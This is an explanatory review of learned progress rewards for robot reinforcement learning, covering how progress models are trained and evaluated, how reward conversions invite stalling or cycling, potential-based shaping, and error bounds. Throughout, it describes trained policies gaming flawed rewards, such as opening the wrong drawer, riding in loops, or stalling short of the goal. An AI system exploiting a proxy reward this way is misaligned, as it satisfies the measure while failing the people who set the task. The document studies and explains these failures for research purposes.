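# Errors in learned progress rewards and the policies they produce

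## What is a learned progress reward, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought a higher total. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that in robotics the reward has usually come from people who label every attempt by hand, or from formulas that engineers tune for one task at a time. A learned progress reward replaces both with a progress model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and returns a score for how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 (not begun) to 1 (complete). Training then pushes the robot towards behaviour that scores higher, even when the score is wrong.

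### The drawer task

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, gave a simulated robot arm the task of opening a middle drawer while a drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer comes out at least 54 mm.

At each step the scene is in some state: the position of the arm, the opening of each drawer. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses the next stretch of motion from what the robot currently observes. The simplest reward for the task is 1 at the step where the drawer passes 54 mm and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of all rewards in an attempt, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

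return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting gives a faster success a higher return. With γ = 0.99, a success at step 50 has a return of about 0.61, while a success at step 100 has a return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

The value function gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. Luo and colleagues' starting policy opened the drawer in 17.2% of attempts. If all of those successes came at step 100, the value of the starting state would be 0.172 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.06. If the gripper has hooked the handle, 20 steps of pulling remain, and the policy succeeds from there 90% of the time, the value of that state is 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74. A policy that often let go of the handle would have a lower value in the same state.

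The true reward is the opening of the middle drawer, read from the simulator, because it measures what the designer wants. Training instead optimises a proxy reward, the progress model's score.

### What a progress score adds

One round of training in the drawer study consists of 126 attempts. With a reward given only for success and a success rate of 17.2%, about 22 attempts earn the reward and the other 104 or so get zero. An attempt that pulled the drawer out 50 mm gets the same zero as one that never touched the handle. If a policy succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, most rounds would contain no successes and so would give it no information. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about long tasks, where successes are rare and a robot makes many decisions before it gets any feedback. A dense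 signal, which arrives throughout the attempt, can credit the step that hooked the handle and penalise the step that lost it.

Experiments support this, with one qualification. Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) to predict three kinds of reward for simulated manipulation tasks: a success label, a continuous progress score, and a progress grade from 1 to 5. They then used each reward to improve a policy. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, and the learned success label did much worse. But each reward was a single value for the whole attempt, so feedback along the way cannot explain the gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress score is easier to learn than a useful success label. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for giving rewards more often,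 using a model that scores every frame. On two simulated tasks, policies trained on its scores were two to four times as sample-efficient as policies trained on success alone.

### How progress models learn their scale

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. In a recording of a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.30. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this fraction as a value function. This is correct up to a constant if the reward is −1/T per step until the robot finishes, with no discounting. An expert at step t has T − t steps left, so the value is −(T − t)/T = t/T − 1, which is the progress label minus one. This holds for the expert who made the recording, but not necessarily for a novice who reaches the same state and then fumbles.

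RynnValue, a current system that learns from timestamps, predicts the seconds left until completion, according to the survey and benchmark *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its labels therefore depend on speed and pauses. If two robots have both pulled the drawer halfway out, the slower one gets the larger number of seconds, even if it makes no mistakes. RynnValue's designers shuffle frames and vary the sampling interval during training to discourage the network from merely counting frames.

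Failed attempts have no obvious time label. If the gripper slips off the handle at frame 60 and never returns, there is no basis for labelling frame 80 as 80% complete. Preferences between attempts avoid this problem, because a judge can often say which of two attempts is better without scoring either. Robometer, a model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, learns from such pairs. Some pairs compare a demonstration with a failure at the same task, and others compare a video that fits the instruction with one that shows a different task. A third group compares a normal video with a copy in which a section is played backwards, to imitate lost progress. Preferences determine the order of scores but not their scale, so Robometer keeps t/T labels on successful demonstrations to set the scale. It also has a separate output for the probability of success.

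A designer can also skip the training and question an existing vision-language model. The TOPReward method (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the video so far and a statement that the video completes the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True". Chen and colleagues used this score rather than ask for a percentage because they suspected that open models are better at understanding video than at producing numbers.

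### What the scores are for

In online training, the score becomes a reward at every step. Robometer's published recipe subtracts a small penalty at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. The same model therefore provides both the reward and the success test. Automatic training of this kind raised a real robot arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, with people needed only to reset the scene.

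Scores can also help choose actions without changing the policy's weights. V-GPS and Hume, two systems in the survey by Liang and colleagues, use value estimates to rank candidate actions so that the robot can carry out the best one. Engineers also use scores to filter data. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to select the 100 most relevant clips for an instruction from a set of unlabelled robot recordings, then trained a policy to imitate them. For ranking and filtering, the score only has to put the better item higher. Using a score as a reward is harder, because training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

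### Wrong target, wrong estimate, wrong conversion

A progress model may have learned to measure elapsed time when the designer wanted it to measure task state, meaning which conditions of the task hold at a given moment. The two rise together on a smooth, successful demonstration but diverge when the robot hesitates. If a demonstrator's gripper hovers in front of a drawer handle from frame 30 to frame 60, the time label climbs from 0.30 to 0.60 while the drawer stays shut. Ma and colleagues found an early case of this error in vision-language models that had not been trained on time labels. When the models were given a video's frames in order, their scores tended to climb steadily whatever the quality of the attempt. To fix this, Ma and colleagues kept the first frame in place as an anchor and shuffled the others, so that the model had to score each image by its content.

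A model may also track the right quantity but estimate it imprecisely. If the drawer moves from 22 to 24 mm, true progress rises from 0.41 to 0.44, but the model might return 0.45 and then 0.42, so that a step forward looks like a setback. The arm may have blocked the camera, or the image may not show how far the task has progressed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot picking up several objects, where the first and second grasps look nearly identical but mark different stages of the task. More varied training data should reduce estimation errors. It helps much less when a model's labels record time, because every additional demonstration carries the same assumption that time measures progress.

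A wrong target and a wrong estimate can be hard to tell apart. In the drawer study, Robometer gives high scores to attempts that open the upper drawer. Its training labels assign zero progress to videos of a task other than the instructed one, so these attempts should score near zero. The high scores therefore look like estimation errors. But the errors are very consistent, and a policy can exploit them just as it would if the target had been "open a drawer".

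Finally, an accurate score can turn into a bad reward. Suppose the score is the drawer's opening divided by 54 mm, the robot receives the full score as its reward at every step, and the attempt ends on completion or at step 100. At step 40 the drawer is open 27 mm, for a score of 0.5. A robot that pulls steadily and finishes at step 50 receives another 0.55 + 0.60 + … + 1.00 = 7.75. A robot that holds the drawer still until step 100 receives another 60 × 0.5 = 30. Stalling gets almost four times as much reward as finishing, even though every score was correct. The standard way to convert the score into a reward without changing which policies are best is potential-based shaping, which adds γ × (next score) − (current score) to the task reward.

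### How researchers measure the errors

Regret is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Suppose policy A opens the middle drawer in 60% of attempts and policy B in 30%, but the progress model gives A an average score of 0.55 and B an average score of 0.70. Training on the score selects B, so the regret is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

Measuring regret requires a trained policy and access to the true reward, so most evaluations of progress models use recorded executions instead. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better item gets the higher score. If three attempts leave the drawer open by 0, 27 and 54 mm and receive scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, the scores order two of the three pairs correctly, so the accuracy is 0.67.

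Kendall's tau puts the same kind of count on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For those three attempts, it is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The tau-a variant counts a tie as neither correct nor reversed, and tau-b also corrects the denominator for ties.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the only labels are success and failure. It is the chance that a randomly drawn success scores higher than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

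Value-order correlation (VOC), introduced by Ma and colleagues, is the correlation between a model's scores and the time order of the frames in a single video, usually of a successful execution. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 on four successive frames give a VOC of 0.80 as a rank correlation and 0.84 as a Pearson correlation, the form in the Robometer paper. VOC figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

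A model can get a perfect VOC without using the video at all. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this in their benchmark by scoring a "model" that ignores the video and returns the normalised time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real model they tested, but its tau-a was zero because every execution, good or bad, ends at the same score. Chen and colleagues, who report high VOC for TOPReward, also warn that VOC measures only temporal ordering, and they test separately whether the score responds to the instruction. In the Robometer experiments, adding preferences and then failed attempts to the training data raised tau on unfamiliar scenes from 0.31 to 0.54 and then 0.64, while VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

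### Accuracy on recorded data and the trained policy

The central question is why a score that looks accurate on recorded data can fail once a policy is trained to raise it. Part of the answer lies in what the recordings contain. On 512 attempts by the starting drawer policy, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850, which most engineers would accept. Luo and colleagues then split the failures into wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer, and all others. The overall figure is exactly a weighted average of the two comparisons:

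AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

where λ is the wrong-object share of all failures. Wrong-object failures made up 14.1% of attempts, which puts λ at about 0.17. Against them alone, the AUROC was .539, barely better than guessing. The other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to mark down, must then have had an AUROC of about .91, and they dominate the average. A policy in training does not have to keep those proportions. It can do more of whatever scores well, and when Luo and colleagues trained against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose along with successes.

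Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give the general form of the problem. Let f(x) be the true reward of a choice x, such as a policy, and g(x) its proxy reward. Let x* be the truly best choice and x̂ the one that the proxy rates highest. For a finite set of choices, their bound on regret reads:

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]} + maxₓ {g(x) − f(x)}

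The minimum is small if there is at least one good choice that the proxy does not badly underrate, but the maximum is small only if the proxy does not overrate any choice by much. For policies A and B above, the minimum is −0.10 and the maximum is 0.40, both at B, and their sum is the regret of 0.30. A low average error on recorded data does little to rule out a large maximum, because one badly overrated policy is enough to produce it, and an optimiser tends to select the policies that the proxy overrates.

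Lee and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that offline accuracy is an effective guide to how training will turn out. They ran reinforcement learning to convergence with several checkpoints of a reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of the resulting policy. The result is useful, but most of their data points come from one model at different stages of its training, on three simulated tasks. A poorly trained checkpoint is likely to be wrong about many things at once. The model in the drawer case is right about most failures and wrong about one kind, which an average over attempts can easily hide.

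How much such an error matters also depends on how hard the designer optimises for the reward. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts can at worst select a bad one from those ten. Each drawer policy, by contrast, went through 40 rounds of 126 attempts, 5,040 in all, and each round moved it towards the behaviour that Robometer had scored highest.

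## Can an accurate progress score still reward going backwards or stalling?

A robot that held the drawer half open received more reward than one that finished, although every progress score was correct. Other ways of converting a score into reward also have faults, and some let a robot gain reward by undoing work and redoing it. To compare these methods, suppose a progress model returns the exact progress Φ of each state, from 0 at the start to 1 on completion.

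Discounting affects every conversion. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

### Rewarding the score itself

The most direct way to use a progress score is to give the robot the score of each new state as its reward, which *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct-reward shaping. The half-open drawer example used this reward with a limit of 100 steps. With no time limit and rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that stays at a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. A robot that takes the last step earns a single reward of 1, because completion ends the attempt. Waiting earns more than finishing after only two steps, with 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1.79.

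A small penalty for each step does not remove the incentive to stall. With a penalty of c, waiting gives a total reward of (0.9 − c) × 100 and finishing gives 1 − c, so finishing gives more only if c exceeds about 0.899. Robometer's recipe includes a small penalty of this kind, and a real robot arm still improved under it. Stalling can therefore be the policy with the highest reward without appearing in a short training run, perhaps because the robot never waits long enough to receive that reward.

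Letting the attempt continue after completion does work, because staying at a score of 1 then earns 100, compared with 90 for staying at 0.9. The experiments in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) use simulated tasks with this structure. Each attempt lasts a fixed 280 or 500 steps, and the robot earns 1 for every step that the object is in its goal position. The drawback is that each attempt takes the full time even if the robot finishes early.

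In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for grid-world games, including one in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the functions gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the game in about 5% of attempts, while agents with a hand-written reward solved it every time. At γ = 0.99, 0.02 per step adds up to as much as 2, twice a completion reward of 1. This function rewarded movement rather than progress, but the same arithmetic applies to a progress reward given at every step.

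### Rewarding increases only

Standing still earns nothing if the reward is the rise in the score. A designer who does not want to punish exploration might also set the reward to zero whenever the score falls:

reward = max(0, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state))

Now a robot can pull the drawer from 0.4 to 0.6, push it back to 0.4 and pull again. If each stroke takes one step, it earns 0.2 on every second step:

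0.2 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 10.05

Opening the drawer fully from 0.4 earns at most 0.6, and only once. Closing the drawer carries no penalty and lets the policy earn the same 0.2 again. Slower strokes reduce the advantage of cycling but don't eliminate it. With ten steps per stroke, cycling earns about 1.05, while finishing at the same speed earns about 0.52.

The best-known case of this problem comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* trained a system to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Riding to the goal is hard to learn from a reward at the goal alone, because the system has to stay upright while finding a specific place, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. According to Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary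 Advice*, the system rode in a loop and collected the additional reward repeatedly. Part of any loop leads towards the goal and part leads away from it. If the system loses less reward by riding away than it gains by riding towards the goal, it gains reward on every lap without having to reach the goal.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure in a soccer robot. The robot earned a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

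### Rewarding only new progress

One way to stop the cycling is to reward a rise only if it takes the score above its previous best in the same attempt. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, use this running-maximum reward for household robots that have to find and fetch objects:

reward = max(0, Φ(next state) − best Φ so far)

The first pull of the drawer from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2, and every repetition earns nothing. The rewards in one attempt cannot add up to more than 1.

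This reward does not penalize a robot for dropping an object and falling from 0.6 to 0.2. The robot also earns nothing for picking the object up again until it passes 0.6, so it gets no guidance during the recovery, when it may need guidance most. The reward also depends on the robot's history. Two robots in the same state, both at 0.5, earn different amounts for reaching 0.6 if one of them has already been at 0.8. A value function that takes only the current camera image as input cannot distinguish the two cases.

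Another weakness with real scores is that one false high score removes most of the later reward. Yong and colleagues give the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, in which the vision-language model briefly mistakes another object for the target. The robot earns 0.8 from the mistake, then nothing for real progress from 0.2 to 0.9, and only the last 0.1 for completing the task.

Their repair compares each score with the median of its neighbours. The neighbours of 0.9 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, with a median of 0.15, so the algorithm treats 0.9 as a spike and sets it to zero. The rewards for the five frames change from 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0 to 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0. The method needs later frames as well as earlier ones, so it runs after the attempt and before the policy update. It also works only when mistakes are brief. If the model misidentifies an object for most of the window, the median shifts too,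 and the false score remains.

Yong and colleagues use the running-maximum reward only to initialise the value function, for 200,000 of 50 million training steps. This also limits the damage the reward can do, although their stated reason is the cost of querying the model. The rest of training uses a reward for completing the task and a measure of how confident the policy is in its own actions.

### Rewarding the plain difference

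If the designer keeps the negative rewards as well, the reward is Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Cycling between 0.4 and 0.6 now alternately earns and loses 0.2. Each gain comes one step before the matching loss and is therefore discounted less, so a net reward of about 0.10 remains over an infinite horizon. Finishing at any reasonable speed earns much more.

The more serious problem is that discounting favours early progress. Suppose a robot has to put five blocks into a box, and Φ is the share of the blocks in the box. One policy tips in four blocks at step 10 and knocks the fifth out of reach, so its score stays at 0.8. Another policy first collects all five on a tray and tips them in together at step 40. Their returns are:

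- four blocks at step 10: 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72
- five blocks at step 40: 1.0 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

The policy that fails the task earns more. This result depends on each score rising all at once. If the two scores rose evenly, over steps 1 to 10 and steps 1 to 40, the returns would be about 0.76 and 0.82, and the policy that completes the task would earn more. Plain differences are therefore most misleading in tasks with long preparation that does not raise the score.

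The reward can also discourage necessary detours. A robot with three blocks in the box may have to take one out to make room, which lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4, and then add the remaining three together k steps later. Counting from the removal, it earns −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99ᵏ. If k is 110 or more, this total is negative, and the robot earns more by standing still than by repairing the mistake and completing the task.

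### The semantic trap

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, make a stronger claim about plain differences. They argue that this reward leads a robot into a "semantic trap", in which it reaches a state with a high score and stays there without completing the task. Their derivation starts from the discounted sum of the differences over n steps, where Φₜ is the score of the state at step t:

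G = (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁)

Each score between the first and the last appears twice. Φ₁, for example, enters with a weight of 1 when the robot arrives in the state and with a weight of −γ when it moves on, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ₁. Collecting the terms gives:

G = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Φₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ

As n grows without limit, the last term goes to zero. Φ₀ is the same for every policy, so maximising G means maximising the discounted sum of the scores themselves. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot should reach a high score quickly and stay there.

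The algebra is correct and explains the preference for early progress, but it does not imply that a robot earns more by stopping at 0.9 than by finishing. A robot that waits at 0.9 earns zero at every step because its score does not change. One that completes the task k steps later earns 0.1 × 0.99ᵏ from the final move, which is always more than zero. The formula also favours finishing, since holding 0.9 for ever contributes 0.01 × 90 = 0.9, while holding 1 for ever contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1. If completion ends the attempt, the last term remains and equals γⁿ⁻¹, which is what the robot would have earned by holding a score of 1 from then on. The incentive to wait just short of the goal arises when the reward at each step is the whole score rather than the plain difference.

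Stalling can still be the better choice if the last move is risky. Suppose the robot is at 0.9 and its final move succeeds 80% of the time, while a failure ruins the work and leaves the score at 0 for good. The expected reward for trying is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, so the robot does better by waiting. If only completion were rewarded, the expected reward would be 0.8 for trying and 0 for waiting. When the reward is the plain change in score, a final move from a score of Φ is worth trying only if its chance of success exceeds Φ, so the robot becomes more cautious as it nears the goal. Tan and colleagues mention this preference for a safe state over a risky completion, which is the part of their argument that is correct.

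Their experiment fits this narrower version. On three real-robot tasks, their full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. When they removed its potential-based shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and they report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stop. A risky final move or a learned score that stops rising shortly before completion could explain this result, but an exact score combined with a safe final move could not.

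### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the general solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A designer can choose any function Φ of the state, call it the potential, and add to the task reward the shaping term

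F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The policies that were best under the task reward alone remain the best ones, even if the function is inaccurate. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, this is the only change to the reward with a general guarantee. Any other addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Plain differences are therefore unsafe to use without checking, though they are not harmful in every task.

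The proof rests on a cancellation. Over n steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

The sum telescopes because every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, with the same weight. If the attempt never ends and the scores are bounded, γⁿΦₙ goes to zero and the total is −Φ₀, whatever the robot does.

The same argument applies from any state onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest Q stays the same.

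In the drawer example, the shaping term is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194 for the pull from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.204 for the push back. A full cycle therefore loses about 0.008 after discounting. Plain differences equal the shaping term plus (1 − γ)Φ(next state), so at γ = 0.99 they include an extra reward of 1% of the next state's score at every step. This extra reward produces both the small net gain from cycling and the preference for early progress.

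The cancellation can fail if the potential depends on the action. Behboudian and colleagues examined a method that learns a potential for each pair of state and action from arbitrary advice. They proved that starting the potential at zero is not enough to protect the best policy, as the method's designers had claimed it was, because the potential moves away from zero during learning and the amount subtracted then differs between actions. They derived a correction, but with it, good advice no longer made learning faster.

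### What happens when the attempt ends

Real attempts end, either on completion or at a time limit, and the sum then keeps the term γⁿΦₙ, which the robot can influence through the state it finishes in. Suppose a robot reaches 0.9 and has one move left before a limit of 100 steps. If it holds still, the leftover term is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.33. If it tries a final move that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise drops the score to 0, it earns on average about 0.146 from a completion reward of 1 and the same from the leftover term, or about 0.29 in total. Holding still therefore earns more, even though it never completes the task.

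Forbes and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in the last state of every attempt, however the attempt ends. The robot that held still then earns nothing for its 0.9, and the robot that tried keeps the 0.15 from the completion reward. (Both also carry the same −Φ₀.)

Setting the last potential to zero means that the final step subtracts the previous potential from the completion reward. A robot that completes the task from a potential of 0.9 receives 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the potential could reach 1.5, the same step would give −0.5. The theorem would still hold, but the robot would be penalized the first time it succeeded. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap their learned potential at 0.9, below the completion reward of 1, so that reaching the goal always gives a positive reward.

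### Why shaping needs a task reward

If the total is −Φ₀ for every policy, shaping alone favors no policy over another. The table compares the rewards for a robot that starts with the drawer at 0.4. The robot can hold still forever, cycle between 0.4 and 0.6 forever with one step per stroke, or open the drawer at a constant speed and finish in 30 steps. Completion ends the attempt, and the potential is zero in the final state.

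| Reward | Hold still | Cycle | Finish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score itself | 40.0 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Increases only | 0 | 10.1 | 0.52 |
| Increases over the best so far | 0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Plain difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Shaping alone | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Shaping plus 1 for completion | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.35 |

A designer who used only shaping would be relying on whatever the leftover term happened to reward, or on accidents of the learning process. With a completion reward of 1, finishing earns 0.75 more than the alternative, the same margin as without shaping.

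Shaping is useful because it makes learning faster. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial Q-values include the potential Φ. The progress score therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable, and the learner can correct that guess through experience of the task reward. A good guess greatly reduces the exploration needed. If Φ equals the optimal value function, the best action in every state is the one with the highest expected immediate shaped reward, so the robot doesn't have to look ahead.

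Müller and Kudenko tested how far this protection extends to a poor learned score. They trained a potential on a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images was closer to the goal. They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an existing method that adds a score learned from such judgements directly to the completion reward. The direct method interfered with learning on three of five simulated tasks, while shaping improved on the completion reward alone in all five. On two further tasks the model's judgements were no better than guessing, but shaping still did slightly better than no shaping. They then replaced the model with a judge that was always wrong. The robot made slower progress at first but still learned to open a door. These comparisons use few runs (five per method, and 20 for the test with the wrong judge), but they agree with the theorem that a bad potential slows learning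 without changing the goal.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Policies trained with shaping succeeded in 81.0% of attempts, against 79.9% with a completion reward alone, but they needed only 395 attempts, instead of 560, to reach 80% of their final success rate. On real robots the gap was much wider, at 95.2% against 68.0%, but the two systems used different learning algorithms, so shaping may account for only part of it.

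The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the task reward that the shaping term is added to. Müller and Kudenko could use a simulator to tell when a task was complete. Tan and colleagues wanted their robots to learn without constant human monitoring, so they count a task as complete when the progress score reaches 0.95. The guarantee then applies to reaching a score of 0.95, which is the same as completing the task only if the score is right. If the model wrongly scores an incomplete state at 0.96, the robot receives the full completion reward, and shaping doesn't correct the error.

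## How does a small value error become a large loss in behaviour?

A false score of 0.96 for an unfinished task is one large error. Much smaller errors can do as much harm if they affect the policy at every step, because a robot that makes a slightly bad choice may face the same choice a moment later and make it again.

### The bound of Singh and Yee

Suppose a network estimates the value of every state, and a robot always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. V-GPS and Hume work roughly like this, ranking candidate actions by estimated value. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) worked out how much reward such a robot can lose when the estimates are slightly wrong.

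Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best policy and V̂(s) the estimate, and suppose the two differ by at most ε in every state. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest

reward + γV̂(next state)

The theorem states that, from any starting state, this policy earns at most 2γε/(1 − γ) less than the best policy. It assumes finitely many states and actions, an attempt that never ends, and a robot that knows the immediate reward and the probability of each next state exactly, so V̂ is the only source of error.

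The proof starts with a single choice. Suppose the best action is a, but the greedy policy picks b because b's estimated value is at least as high. The estimate can be too low by at most ε for the state after a and too high by at most ε for the state after b. Both errors are multiplied by γ because they concern the next step. If the robot acted perfectly from then on, choosing b would therefore reduce its return by at most 2γε.

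But the robot does not act perfectly from then on, because it keeps using the same estimates. Let L be the largest loss from any state. The loss from that worst state is at most 2γε for the present choice, plus the loss from the next state, which is at most L and counts with weight γ:

L ≤ 2γε + γL, so L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

The factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 18 at γ = 0.9, 198 at γ = 0.99 and 1,998 at γ = 0.999. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, no policy can lose more than 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is uninformative once the value error ε reaches about 0.005. The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* give a similar example, in which an error guarantee of 0.5 is useless because the best achievable value is 0.01.

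### Two cases that reach the bound

In the simplest case that reaches the bound, a robot in state A can move to a resting state B, where it stays for free, or remain in A at a cost of 2γε per step. Moving is free, so both states have a true value of 0. Now let the estimate overrate A by ε and underrate B by ε. The two actions then look like this:

- move to B: 0 + γ × (−ε) = −γε
- stay in A: −2γε + γ × ε = −γε

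The choices tie, so the robot may stay. At the next step it is still in A with the same estimates, so it may stay forever. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it loses 0.0198 per step, for a total loss of 0.0198/0.01 = 1.98, which exactly equals the bound. If the penalty for staying were slightly smaller, there would be no tie and the robot would always stay. This example shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions, although it is loose in many problems and the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as quite likely loose.

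The same thing can happen in an ordinary task with no per-step penalties. Suppose a robot is 50 steps from opening the drawer, with a reward of 1 on completion and γ = 0.99. Its current state is worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 and the next is worth 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.611. The two differ by only 0.006 because delaying success by one step reduces its value by 1%. If the network overestimates the current state and underestimates the next, each by 0.0031, holding still looks better than moving. The robot holds still, sees the same image, and makes the same choice again. It loses the whole 0.605, which is again the loss the formula gives for an error of that size.

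A lower discount factor shrinks the factor in the bound, but it doesn't help this robot much. At γ = 0.9, success 50 steps away is worth only 0.005, and neighbouring states differ by less than before. At any discount factor, an error of about 0.0037 can make a robot 50 steps from the goal stall. Singh and Yee also warn that when γ is small, a policy that never reaches the goal may have a value close to the best one, so a small loss in discounted reward does not always mean that the policy nearly succeeds.

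Both cases depend on where the errors fall. If the network overrated every state by the same 0.01, every action would gain 0.0099 and the robot would choose as before. The proof also shows that a greedy robot never prefers an action whose true value is more than 2γε below that of the best one. Letting go of the handle may lose far more value than that, in which case a robot whose network has small errors will avoid it. Pausing for one step loses very little, so small errors are much more likely to cause stalling than gross blunders.

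Guaranteeing good behaviour can also take far more data than guaranteeing accurate values. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies learning from a simulator with objectives that may account for risk. In its analysis, guaranteeing a policy within ε of the best takes 4γ²/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as guaranteeing values within ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. At γ = 0.99, that is about 39,000 times as many. For ordinary expected reward, however, the paper cites earlier work in which about the same number of samples is enough for both, at least over some range of ε. So although the worst case can occur, errors from random sampling do not necessarily combine in the way that produces it.

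### Errors in the reward

A progress model more often supplies the reward than the value estimate. Suppose its reward is wrong by at most ε at each step. The return of any policy then changes by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

A learned reward that is wrong by up to ε per step can overrate a bad policy by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best one by the same amount, so training on it can produce a regret as large as 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.005 per step, this bound is 1.0, which is the value of the whole task.

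Suppose a robot can settle permanently in one of two positions. The true reward is 0.01 per step in the first and 0 in the second, but the model gives 0.005 to both. Each estimate is off by only 0.005, so a person comparing them with the true rewards would probably call the model accurate. But the learned reward doesn't favour either position, and if the robot settles in the second, it loses 0.01 × 100 = 1.

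Value errors and reward errors add up. Singh and Yee extend their theorem to a robot that also misjudges the immediate reward by at most δ, and the bound on the loss becomes (2γε + 2δ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a value error of 0.01 and a reward error of 0.005, the bound is 2.98.

Reward errors accumulate because they act as a second reward. For any policy,

proxy return = true return + discounted sum of the errors

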